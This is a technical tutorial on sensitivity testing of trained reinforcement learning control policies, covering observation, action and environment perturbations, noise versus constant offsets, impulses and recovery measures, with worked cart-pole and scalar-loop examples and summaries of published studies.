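# Sensitivity testing of reinforcement learning policies with designed experiments

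## The trained policy, its control loop and what a sensitivity test measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the program observes to the action it takes. Engineers use such policies to make robots walk, fly drones and move robot arms. They do much of the training in simulators, where a crash damages no hardware.

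By default, a simulator is more exact than a real machine. Its sensor readings have no error, its motors deliver precisely the commanded force, and its masses and lengths match the configuration file. Sensitivity testing measures how much a trained policy's performance changes when those conditions no longer hold. The tester freezes the policy's weights (the numbers that training adjusted), deliberately introduces errors of known size, called perturbations, and records the outcome. This is simple with one kind of error, but eight or ten kinds that may act together soon produce too many combinations to run. Testers therefore use methods from the design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with how to separate the effects of several causes with a small set of trials.

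### A cart that balances a pole

The usual teaching example is the cart-pole. A pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart on a frictionless track, and only pushing the cart left or right can keep the pole up. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a reference page from an open-source library of simulated tasks, gives the details. The state is the true condition of the system: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The observation is the four numbers the policy receives, which equal the state in the undisturbed simulator. The action is a push of fixed strength, left or right.

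Each push and its consequence make up one time step, which earns a reward of +1. An episode is one attempt. It starts with all four values set at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward of an episode, which here is the number of steps it lasts, at most 500. Many tasks weight early rewards more heavily. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \ldots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 in their example. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain sum.

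### Once round the control loop

Suppose the pole leans two degrees to the right. A sensor, or in simulation a line of code, turns that state into an observation. The policy maps the observation to an action, say a push to the right, and a motor carries it out. The true state and the force actually applied then determine the next state and a reward, and the loop repeats. In code, this last part is a single call in which, as Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes it, the program passes in an action and gets back a new observation and a reward.

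A perturbation can enter this loop through three channels. In the observation channel, the sensor reading is wrong. For example, the pole leans two degrees right, the sensor reads one degree left, and the policy pushes the wrong way. The physics is unchanged, so the error affects the pole only through the action the policy picks. In the action channel, the policy picks the right push but the motor delivers something else, such as a weaker force or the same force one step late. In the environment channel, the reading and the command are both accurate, but the pole is longer than it was in training, something taps it, or the episode starts from a lean that training never included.

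Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, put this loop into symbols, with what they call a disruptor at each entry point. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation, $a_t$ for the action the policy chooses and $a'_t$ for the action the motor carries out. One trip round the loop is then

$$o_t = D_s(s_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \quad a'_t = D_a(a_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a'_t).$$

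Here $\pi$ is the policy, $D_s$ distorts the reading, and $D_a$ distorts the command. $P$ is the physics, which may differ from the nominal physics $P^0$ of the undisturbed simulator. If neither distortion changes its input and $P = P^0$, the loop is the nominal one. The next state depends on the true state $s_t$ and not directly on the reading $o_t$.

The channel is where the tester introduced the error, and the policy often cannot identify it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that noise added after the policy's output amounts to a change in how the world responds to the chosen action. For example, a weak motor and a heavy cart can look much alike to the policy. The outcome alone may not reveal the channel, which is a reason to log it for every perturbation.

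Current test suites sort their perturbations in roughly this way. Gu and colleagues' Robust-Gymnasium offers over sixty tasks, from simulated runners to robot arms and dexterous hands, and lets the user attach disruptors to observations, actions and the environment, singly or together. A random disruptor draws from a Gaussian or uniform distribution, while an adversarial one uses values chosen to degrade the policy's performance. The environment disruptor can also change the robot's own body (for instance, its torso length from 0.3 to 0.5) or disturb the workspace around it. The user also decides whether a disruptor acts at every step, once per episode or at intervals, and whether it acts during training or only in the test.

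Other suites classify perturbations slightly differently. *OmniPiano* (2026), in which simulated hands play the piano, separates signal perturbations from environment perturbations, such as changes to gravity, key friction and initial hand pose. *RobustRLlib* (2026) puts delayed actions in their own class, whereas the three-channel scheme would count them as action perturbations. *MSK-Bench* (2026), for simulated musculoskeletal bodies, uses action noise, observation noise and randomised dynamics. Robust-Gymnasium and *OmniPiano* also perturb the reward. That makes sense for studying training, but reward noise cannot change the behaviour of a frozen policy, which does not use the reward.

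### Why a high return says little about perturbed conditions

A cart-pole policy earns the same +1 reward whether the pole is upright or leaning at 11 degrees, so a policy with a wide margin and one that stays near the limit can both score a perfect 500 in every episode. A good policy also rarely leaves the neighbourhood of the upright position, so its return carries almost no information about what it would do elsewhere. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) addresses a similar gap. It trained a cart-pole agent from near-central starts on a platform reaching 2.4 units each way, then analysed the agent on larger platforms, where the cart can reach positions outside the training bounds.

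Performance can drop very sharply when the physical parameters differ from those used in training. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) to train a cart-pole policy in one fixed simulator. Their cart-pole takes a force of any size instead of a fixed push. The root-mean-square error from the goal state was 0.179 under nominal conditions and rose to 17.3 when they multiplied the pole length, pole mass and cart mass by 1.5.

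The obvious remedy is to vary the conditions during training, which is called domain randomisation. Glossop and colleagues tried three widths of variation, and their results show both the benefits and the limits of this technique.

| Pole lengths in training | Error, nominal | Error, parameters × 1.5 | Error, parameters × 8 | Error, random taps on the pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.179 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
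| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.148 | 11.4 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.160 | 0.325 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.276 | 0.181 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the pole length by 1.5 gives 0.75. This is just outside the narrowest randomised range, and the policy trained on that range still has an error above 11. The two wider ranges include this length, and the error nearly vanishes for the policies trained on them. Multiplying by 8 gives a length of 4, which is beyond every range in the table, and even the most broadly trained policy then has an error about thirteen times its nominal one. Variation in training therefore widens the range of conditions the policy can handle, but someone still has to find the new limit.

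*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) had reported the same pattern across six tasks, measured by the percentage of successful episodes. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PPO succeeded in 97% of episodes when training and test both used the default body, and in 95% when both drew from the same range of bodies. Its extrapolation score, which combines three cases where the test conditions differ from the training conditions, was 39%. On cart-pole, the three figures were 100%, 100% and 86%. The exact sizes of these drops deserve little weight, because Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default would struggle and then fail.

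Varied training can also protect against one kind of error but not another, or make performance worse. Glossop and colleagues tested RAP, a method that trains the policy against a population of adversaries interfering with its actions. Under random taps on the pole, its error was between 16 and 20, compared with 20 for plain PPO. When they added white noise to the observations during training, performance fell to nearly zero. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this drop as an open question about how noise affects learning. A tester therefore cannot infer how robust a policy is from the fact that it was trained with noise.

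### Sensitivity, robustness and worst-case search

People use "robust" loosely for three different findings. They need different experiments, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

Sensitivity is the change in the response (the measured outcome) per unit of perturbation. In the simplest case, it is the response under the perturbation minus the nominal response, divided by the size of the perturbation. Ranking channels by sensitivity is meaningful only if the perturbations share a scale. Glossop and colleagues concluded that their policies coped better with action disturbances than with disturbances to observations or dynamics, but they measured action disturbances in newtons and observation disturbances in metres, radians and their rates. Sensor noise, for example, can be expressed relative to how much each reading normally varies, as *RobustRLlib* does. Sensitivity is also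 local, meaning that it can change with the size of the perturbation. In the table above, the fixed-simulator policy has a smaller error at 8 times the nominal parameters than at 1.5 times, so a straight line through the first two points would have predicted the third badly.

A policy is robust over a range of conditions if its performance stays acceptable throughout that range, and the application determines the threshold for acceptable performance. If an error of 0.5 were tolerable on the cart-pole, the most broadly trained policy would pass at 1.5 times the nominal parameters and fail at 8 times, crossing the threshold somewhere in the untested range between them. Sensitivity is a rate of change, so it can rank disturbances differently than robustness does. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* re-examined Robust-Gymnasium results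 for policies trained without noise and then tested with noise of standard deviation 0.10 and 0.15. Observation noise caused high losses at both levels. Action noise caused lower losses at both, but the losses increased more from one level to the other. Over that interval, the policies were more sensitive to action noise but still performed better under it.

In a worst-case search, an adversary tries to make the policy fail by choosing the most damaging perturbation it can within fixed limits. The adversary may be an optimiser or another trained network. Gu and colleagues used a large language model, which received the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the policy to act on. On a simulated four-legged robot, these attacks reduced PPO's performance more than uniform random noise from the same interval, 0.2 to 0.8. Because the limits were equal, the extra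 damage came from how the adversary chose its values. Attacks every 100 steps also did more harm than attacks every 500 steps. A failure found this way shows that the policy can fail, but not how often it would fail by chance. If the search finds no failure, a different adversary or a larger search budget might still find one.

Much of the reinforcement learning literature uses "sensitivity" in a different sense, for how results depend on hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm such as its learning rate. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that some normalisation techniques improve performance but also make an algorithm more dependent on its settings. Training with a changed hyperparameter produces a new policy with new weights. Patterson and colleagues distinguish an algorithm from the individual agents it produces,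 which differ even under identical settings because they start from different random weights and have different experience. A sensitivity test applies to one such agent, so its results do not carry over to a retrained copy.

### From a list of errors to a stated bound

The terms for planning a test come from experimental design. A factor is a quantity the tester varies on purpose, such as pole length or the noise on the angle reading. Its levels are the values it takes, such as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for pole length. A test condition is one combination of levels, such as a pole length of 0.6 with angle noise of one degree. The tester repeats each condition over many episodes. The response is what the tester measures in each episode, such as success or failure, return, or the largest lean of the pole.

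The repetition is necessary because random starts and noise make a frozen policy's return vary from run to run. An average can hide the variation that matters. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, illustrate this with two imagined kitchen robots that have the same expected return. One cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, while the other cooks a decent breakfast every day.

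Return can also be a poor response for other reasons. Packer and colleagues preferred success rates partly because a heavier torso changes the energy penalty in the reward, which shifts the return even when the robot walks the required 20 metres as before. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, applied eight perturbations to 21 frozen HalfCheetah policies and found that an alarm based on reward went off in only 44% of the trials. That figure comes from a single task, and some of the perturbations were as mild as 1% noise, which a policy may tolerate without losing reward. Still, the result suggests recording a physical quantity, such as peak deviation, alongside the return.

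The work then runs in this order, for a toy cart as much as for an emergency-descent controller:

1. Freeze the policy, write down the nominal conditions, and run enough undisturbed episodes to learn how much the response varies by itself.
2. List what can go wrong in each channel on the real system, and give every error a form and a range, from data sheets, logs or measurements.
3. Choose the response and decide what counts as acceptable before any results come in.
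4. Turn the errors into factors and levels and select the combinations to run, for example with a factorial design, which varies several factors together.
5. Run each test condition over many episodes and keep the random seeds, so that anyone can replay a failure.
6. Estimate how much each factor moves the response, and whether the effect of one depends on the level of another.
7. State a performance bound: performance is at least a given value, under the listed perturbations, with a given confidence.

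The bound from the last step covers only the channels and ranges listed in the second step, so a policy that tolerates every tested level of sensor noise may still fail when a sensor freezes.

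## Random noise and tolerance errors in observations and actions

For each error, the tester needs to specify a formula, a size and a rule for when the value changes. The rule is easy to overlook. Two sensors can have the same data sheet even if one has an error of up to two degrees that varies in size and direction at every reading, and the other always reads two degrees too high. A policy may tolerate one sensor and fail with the other.

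### How the error enters the loop

The tester perturbs observations by giving the policy $o_t + e_t$ instead of the reading $o_t$, where $e_t$ is the observation error at step $t$. The tester perturbs actions by passing $a_t + d_t$ to the plant (the machine under control) instead of the chosen action $a_t$, where $d_t$ is the action error. Either change takes a few lines of code between the simulator and the policy.

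A common choice is to draw the error from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, afresh at every step. You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, did this in both channels. Their simulator accepts only actions between −1 and 1, so they clipped the noisy action to that range before applying it. Real motors have limits too, which is why the clipping belongs after the addition:

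$$a'_t = \mathrm{clip}(a_t + d_t,\; -a_{\max},\; a_{\max}).$$

Clipping can bias zero-mean noise, though. When the policy commands full force, $a_t = a_{\max}$, half of the draws would push the force past the limit and so have no effect, while the other half reduce it. For Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, this lowers the average delivered force by about $0.4\sigma$, as a slightly weak motor would. The tester can detect this by logging the delivered action alongside the drawn error.

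A fuller model of a faulty reading has four parts:

$$\tilde{o}_t = (1+g)\,o_{t-\tau} + b + n_t.$$

Here $g$ is a gain error (0.05 for a sensor that reads 5% too high), $\tau$ is a delay in time steps, $b$ is a constant offset and $n_t$ is the noise. The same form works for actions, with clipping as the last step. On real hardware, $g$ and $b$ often stay nearly fixed throughout an episode but differ between units.

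### Choosing the distribution and the size

A tolerance such as "accurate to ±2 degrees" does not specify the distribution of the errors. If 2 degrees is a hard limit, a uniform distribution over the interval is a natural choice, with a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{3}$, or 1.15 degrees. If the manufacturer means two or three standard deviations, a Gaussian fits better. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so an episode of 1,000 steps will contain about three draws beyond three standard deviations. A policy that passes with uniform noise and fails with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation may be failing because of those few large errors.

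Each signal also needs its own noise level, because the signals have different units, such as metres and radians. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) sets a standard deviation of 0.001 for position and velocity errors and 0.002 for orientation and angular velocity. It adds no noise to the previous motor commands, which are also policy inputs. That makes sense, since the controller stores these commands and does not need to measure them. These are training settings, but a test can set the noise for each signal in the same way.

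Testers can take noise sizes from a sensor specification and scale them all together. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2020) trained simulated highway policies with uniform noise up to a set maximum for each signal, such as 0.05 metres for the distance to the lane markings and 1 metre for the distance to other cars. They then froze ten trained policies and multiplied every maximum by a factor $M$. Reward changed little up to $M = 7$, at which the lane reading can be wrong by up to 0.35 metres.

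Scaling noise by the average size of a signal can make the noise much larger than the signal's variation. In *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning* (Paris, Beneddine and Dandois, 2020), a policy reads twelve pressure sensors behind a simulated cylinder and controls two air jets to reduce drag. The pressure varies only slightly around its average, so noise set to 0.1 of that average was more than five times as large as the variation the policy relies on. Drag reduction still fell only from 18.4% to 17.8%, and it was 13.1% when the noise equalled the average pressure. Paris and colleagues suggest that the policy may have benefited because the errors in successive measurements were unrelated. A loop with a single state variable shows how much that can help.

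### A loop small enough to solve by hand

Let $x$ be the distance from a target. At every step, the policy reads $x$ and moves back by a fraction $k$ of the reading. With a reading error $e$, the next distance is

$$x' = x - k(x+e) = (1-k)x - ke.$$

Suppose first that $e$ is drawn afresh at each step with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The new error is unrelated to the current $x$, so the two variances add. Once the loop has settled, the variance $V$ of $x$ no longer changes, which gives

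$$V = (1-k)^2V + k^2s^2, \qquad V = \frac{k}{2-k}\,s^2.$$

For $k = 0.5$ this is $s^2/3$. The policy corrects only half of each reading, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

If the reading is wrong by a constant $b$, the loop is at equilibrium when $x' = x$, which requires $x + b = 0$, so $x = -b$. The reading is then zero, so the policy makes no correction even though the state has shifted by the full offset. This equilibrium does not depend on $k$, so no choice of $k$ would help.

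When an error $d$ is added to the action, the state updates as $x' = (1-k)x + d$. If $d$ is drawn independently at each step with variance $s^2$, the long-run variance of the state is $s^2/(1-(1-k)^2)$. A constant $d$ shifts the state's equilibrium from 0 to $d/k$.

| Error | Effect on the state, $k = 0.5$ | Effect on the state, $k = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reading noise, variance $s^2$ | variance $s^2/3$ | variance $s^2/19$ |
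| Constant reading offset $b$ | shift of $-b$ | shift of $-b$ |
| Action noise, variance $s^2$ | variance $4s^2/3$ | variance about $5.3s^2$ |
| Constant action offset $d$ | shift of $2d$ | shift of $10d$ |

The sensor in the earlier example is accurate to ±2 degrees, and the requirement might be a root-mean-square deviation below 1 degree in each episode. If the tester draws a uniform error at every step, the state's standard deviation is $1.15/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.67 degrees, and almost every long episode passes. If the tester keeps the same policy, sensor and error distribution but draws the error only once per episode, an episode fails whenever the offset exceeds 1 degree in either direction, which happens half the time.

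A policy that corrects more weakly widens this gap. At $k = 0.1$ the loop filters out nearly all the reading noise, so the policy would look excellent in a test with only reading noise. But the reading offset comes through as fully as before, and both kinds of action error do more damage.

In a system with several state variables, a constant error in one sensor can also shift a different variable. For example, a cart-pole controller may push in proportion to a weighted sum of its four readings. If its angle sensor has such an error, the cart must move off-centre until its position reading cancels the false angle, because the pole can only rest upright. If one degree of lean has the same weight as 0.5 units of cart position, a 4-degree error leaves the cart 2 units from the centre, and the return is still 500. A 5-degree error would require 2.5 units, which is beyond the 2.4-unit limit, so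 the episode ends early.

### Correlated errors, delays and gain errors

Many real errors lie between fresh noise and a constant. A temperature drift, for example, changes over minutes. The usual model carries part of each error over to the next step:

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\,e_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;s\,w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a fresh Gaussian draw with variance 1. The error keeps the variance $s^2$ for any correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, the variance of the state is

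$$V = \frac{s^2}{3}\cdot\frac{2+\rho}{2-\rho}.$$

This equals $s^2/3$ at $\rho = 0$ and approaches $s^2$ as $\rho$ approaches 1. At $\rho = 0.9$ it is $0.88s^2$, so an error that fades over about ten steps does almost as much damage here as a permanent one.

A delay affects the loop's stability but not its resting point. If the policy reads the distance from one step ago, the loop becomes $x_{t+1} = x_t - kx_{t-1}$. With $k = 0.5$ and a start at 1, the state overshoots to −0.25 and then settles. With a three-step delay, the swings grow without limit. Because the loop becomes unstable only past a threshold, a tester who tries only a one-step delay may conclude that delay is harmless.

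A gain error in either channel changes the effective $k$. If a motor delivers 80% of the command, the effective $k$ drops from 0.5 to 0.4, so the loop corrects more slowly but still reaches its target. A sensor gain error also causes an offset when the target is not zero. If the policy should hold $x$ at 10 and the sensor reads 5% too high, the loop settles at $10/1.05$, or about 9.5. The size of the offset depends on the target, which a test at a single target can miss.

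### Evidence that offsets and noise differ in practice

Few studies test the same policy with both random noise and tolerance errors. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) did so for a robot hand, first adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to the observations, then adding the same noise plus an offset that stayed constant through each episode. A small error in a camera's estimated position can cause such an offset. Training used noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and performance stayed above 60% on both tasks when this was raised to 3 cm. On the syringe task, however, the larger offsets reduced performance below that of a policy that received only the robot's own joint readings.

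The scalar loop also shows why a single-step check misses this. An offset $b$ changes the first action by only $b/2$ when $k = 0.5$, but the state then moves to $-b/2$, $-3b/4$, $-7b/8$ and on towards $-b$. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) measured both stages in simulated robot arms. Its policies were trained to copy human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but a test on frozen weights works the same way. In all 15 policies that passed the study's checks, the response to a persistent offset was larger with the loop closed than the open-loop measurement implied. Eight of them met the stricter prediction that the policy follows the offset completely, but the other seven did not, so the scalar loop is only a guide.

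A fixed tolerance error can also cause a reading error that varies. When *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) moved the sensors in a simulated flow slightly from their trained positions, the policy typically performed poorly unless it had been adapted to the new layout. The displacement stays the same, but the reading error it causes changes with the flow. A tester should therefore shift the sensor's mounting position in the simulator and compute the reading at the new position.

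Duan and colleagues found that 0.35 metres of lane noise did little harm. Their policies ran at 40 steps per second with errors drawn separately for each observation, and the steering output was a change in wheel angle, which tends to average such errors out. The finding therefore does not cover a constant error, such as a camera mounted 0.35 metres off-centre.

### Where the linear picture fails

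In the scalar loop, doubling the error doubles its effect, and zero-mean noise leaves the average state at zero. Neural policies guarantee neither. For a policy $\pi$ with a smooth output and a single reading, small noise of variance $s^2$ changes the average action to approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(o+e)] \approx \pi(o) + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\pi''(o).$$

The extra term is zero for a linear policy. Where the output curves, for instance as it levels off near full force, zero-mean noise also shifts the average action. Noise and offsets then interact, so the tester cannot simply add their separate effects.

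Large errors can push readings outside the range that occurred in training, where the slope of the policy near normal readings predicts very little about its behaviour. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of large errors in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, using a simulated robot that crosses a 10-by-10-metre maze with a laser distance sensor. Inside a rectangular zone, they added Gaussian noise of up to 5 metres to every distance reading. They ran each 100-episode test five times. The PPO policy reached the goal in 83.0% of episodes without a noise zone and in 35.2% with a 7-by-7-metre zone. For TD3, another standard training algorithm, the figures were 87.2% and 51.4%.

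The robot's paths explain part of the drop. In one set of 100 episodes with the large noise zone, the PPO policy reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times, and ran out of time in the other 50, often after moving very little. A PPO policy trained with smaller noise zones reached the goal 49 times under the same test but crashed 51 times. Which policy is better therefore depends on whether reaching the goal more often matters more than avoiding collisions.

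### Trained policies against a controller without sensors

Noise tests rarely reveal whether the policy needed the sensor in the first place. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, found a way to check. They built a controller that moves each joint along a sine wave and takes no observations at all:

$$q_i(t) = a_i\sin(\theta_i(t)+\varphi_i)+b_i.$$

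Here $q_i$ is the desired position of joint $i$, and an optimiser set the amplitude $a_i$, phase shift $\varphi_i$, offset $b_i$ and the speeds at which the phase $\theta_i$ advances. The study compared the oscillators with four learning algorithms on five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks, training each ten times with different random seeds. Without perturbations, the oscillators did about as well as PPO. SAC (soft actor-critic) did much better on most tasks, with a return of 10,538 against 2,400 on HalfCheetah.

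Raffin and colleagues then added Gaussian noise of various strengths to a single sensor, the first entry in the observation. In separate tests, they replaced that reading with a constant 0 or a constant 5. SAC's performance fell rapidly. PPO and ARS, which trains simple linear policies, held up better but also lost performance. The oscillators were unaffected, as expected from their design. The test slightly favors them, because a low-level controller still used joint readings to turn desired positions into forces. Raffin and colleagues counted this controller as part of the environment and added no noise to its readings.

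Another SAC policy, trained with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on that same sensor, learned to disregard the reading and performed well under noise. Together with the oscillators' results, this suggests that good performance never required the sensor. The ordinary SAC policy depended on an input it did not need, and its nominal return did not reveal this. Perturbing one sensor at a time exposes such a dependence, which noise on all sensors at once would have hidden.

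On a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints, the ranking reversed. SAC's walking speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, while the oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC's commands changed very rapidly, and the simulation did not include the motors' dynamics. The experiment was small, with only ten test episodes on one robot, but it shows how much an unmodelled error in the action channel can reduce performance.

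### Recent tests with noise in both channels

You et al. (2025) tested MTC, their method that adds a reward for movements that form simple, repetitive patterns, in the hope that such behaviour is harder to disrupt. They trained 20 policies per method on each of eight simulated control tasks and ran 30 test episodes per policy, with observation noise between 0.02 and 0.1. MTC had the highest average score under both observation and action noise.

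That ranking mixes robustness with noise-free performance, because MTC often scored higher even without noise. On a task where a one-legged hopping robot has to stand, it scored 933 without noise, against 683 for SAC. You et al. recognise the problem and separately examine a task where the noise-free scores are almost equal, at 983 for MTC and 985 for SAC. MTC still earned more there under strong noise in both observations and actions, which is better evidence of robustness, though it comes from a single task. Another remedy is to report each policy's loss as a percentage of its own noise-free score. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) does this for five strengths of observation noise. Across six locomotion tasks, its method beat all the alternatives under action noise, but under observation noise it did so only when the noise was small.

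You and colleagues also tested robot-arm tasks, with 20 runs per method. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | Action noise 2.0, MTC | Action noise 2.0, SAC | Observation noise 0.05, MTC | Observation noise 0.05, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a handle sideways | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Lock a door | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Slide a plate back | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
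| Insert a peg | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the plate task, MTC does better under action noise but worse under observation noise, so neither policy is more robust to both. The peg results cannot rank the methods, because noise can barely lower the success rate of a policy that already fails nearly every time. The action noise is also less extreme than it looks. If the clipping at ±1 applied here too, a command of zero would end up at one of the limits about 62% of the time, and stronger noise could add little. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a claim of robustness should name both the component and the specific change tested, because tolerance of one change does not ensure tolerance of another, even in the same component.

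### Running noise and offsets in one test

Random offsets need many more episodes than random noise for the same coverage. In the experiments by You and colleagues, each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 30 episodes contain 30,000 noise draws for each signal. If they had drawn an offset once per episode, those 30 episodes would have contained only 30 offsets, with perhaps one or two near the edge of the tolerance.

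Setting the offset on purpose usually takes fewer episodes than drawing it at random. For an angle sensor with a tolerance of ±2 degrees, the tester runs one batch of episodes at −2, one at 0 and one at +2, with fresh noise in every batch. Both signs are necessary because a policy may lean towards one side and have less margin for error there. The batch at 0 isolates the effect of the noise, and the difference between batches gives the effect of the offset. If the data sheet does not separate offset from noise, the tester can assign the whole tolerance to the offset in one set of runs and to the noise in another.

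## Impulses and stuck signals

A connector can lose contact for a tenth of a second, a gust can hit a drone once, and a motor can briefly jam at full force. Such errors are large but short, and much of what matters is whether the policy regains control of the system after they end.

### Adding an error and overwriting a signal

Three numbers describe an impulse: its amplitude $A$, its duration $D$ in time steps, and its onset $t_0$, the step at which it starts. In the observation channel, an additive impulse changes the reading to

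$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t + A \quad \text{for } t_0 \le t < t_0 + D$$

and leaves it unchanged at all other times. An impulse on the action has the same form. In the environment channel, the impulse is a physical force, such as a tap on the pole.

A stuck signal needs a different model, because the fault replaces the reading with a value $c$ that does not depend on the state. This value may be the last reading before the fault, a default such as zero, or an end of the sensor's range. In the action channel, a motor driven to its limit delivers $a_{\max}$ whatever the policy commands. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) simulated sensors that repeat their last value and sensors that drop out and send a default, varying both the probability and the length of the faults. Both types of fault clearly reduced performance on four simulated tasks. The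 agents appear to have been trained with the faults present, so a frozen policy trained without them could do worse.

The choice of fault model matters in the scalar loop from the previous section, where the policy moves $x$ back by a fraction $k$ of the reading. An additive error of 0.2 shifts the state by at most 0.2. If the sensor sticks at 0.2 instead, the policy subtracts $0.2k$ at every step, whatever the state is. With $k = 0.5$, a 40-step fault moves the state by 4 units.

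A sensor stuck at exactly zero has no effect in this loop until something else pushes the state, and then the policy makes no correction. A tester who freezes a sensor while the system rests at its target may therefore see no change. A small push during the fault reveals the missing feedback.

### Measuring recovery

Return is not very sensitive to short events, because ten bad steps make up only 2% of a 500-step episode. Three other responses suit impulses better: whether the system recovers, its peak deviation, and the time it takes to get back within a band around the target. The tester sets the band from undisturbed runs and counts an episode as recovered only if the state enters the band before a deadline and stays there. If the state didn't have to stay, an episode in which it passed through the band before a crash would count as recovered.

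Control engineers have long used such measures. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor* (Javeed and López Jiménez, 2023), a student project on a small drone, compared controller settings by their response to a sudden change of target. The response settled in 1.20 seconds with the settings tuned by reinforcement learning and in 1.40 seconds with the default settings. The peaks were almost equal, at 1.000 and 1.007 respectively, so comparing peaks alone would not have shown the difference in speed.

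A failed episode has no return time, so averaging return time over recoveries alone can make a worse policy look faster. Suppose one policy recovers from five mild pushes in 20 steps each and from five hard ones in 80 steps each, while another recovers only from the mild ones, also in 20 steps each. The first policy averages 50 steps and the second 20. The tester should first report the share of episodes that recovered, and should rank every failure as slower than any recovery when taking a median.

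Some systems also have a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested policies with such a filter under constant, periodic and impulse disturbances. Every episode ended safely, but the filter intervened more often as the disturbances grew in amplitude. The success rate stayed flat, so the effect of larger disturbances on the policies was visible only in the log of interventions.

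### From smooth decay to sudden failure

In the scalar loop, an action impulse of size $d$ that lasts one step moves the state from 0 to $d$. Every later step multiplies the deviation by $1-k$, so after $t$ more steps

$$x_t = (1-k)^t\,d.$$

With $k = 0.5$, a push of 8 shrinks to 0.5 in four steps, and a push of 16 in five. Doubling the push adds one step, and the loop can recover from a push of any size. An impulse of size $A$ in the reading moves the state by only $-kA$, and the deviation then decays in the same way. A loop with a small $k$ therefore barely responds to a sensor glitch but takes a long time to recover from a push.

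Real motors have limited force, and a pole falls if left alone. Both facts fit into one line:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - \mathrm{clip}(0.7\,x_t,\,-1,\,1).$$

Without control, the deviation $x$ grows by 20% per step. The policy applies a correction of $0.7x$, but the motor delivers at most 1. Near the target, this is the linear loop with $k = 0.5$. Once the motor reaches its limit, the next deviation is $1.2x - 1$, which equals $x$ at $x = 5$. The deviation shrinks below 5 and grows above it, where the 20% growth exceeds the motor's maximum correction.

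| Deviation after the push | Steps to return within 0.5, linear loop | Steps with limited motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 4.9 | 4 | 22 |
| 5.1 | 4 | never |

The states from which the system returns form its region of recovery, or basin of attraction. Here it ends at 5, and the recovery rate drops from 100% to zero as the push crosses that edge. A tester who tried pushes of 1, 2 and 4 and recorded only whether the system recovered would have no sign that a larger push could fail. Return times give some warning because they rise steeply near the edge. Random noise turns the sharp edge into a narrow range of amplitudes in which some episodes recover and others fail, so the tester needs more episodes there.

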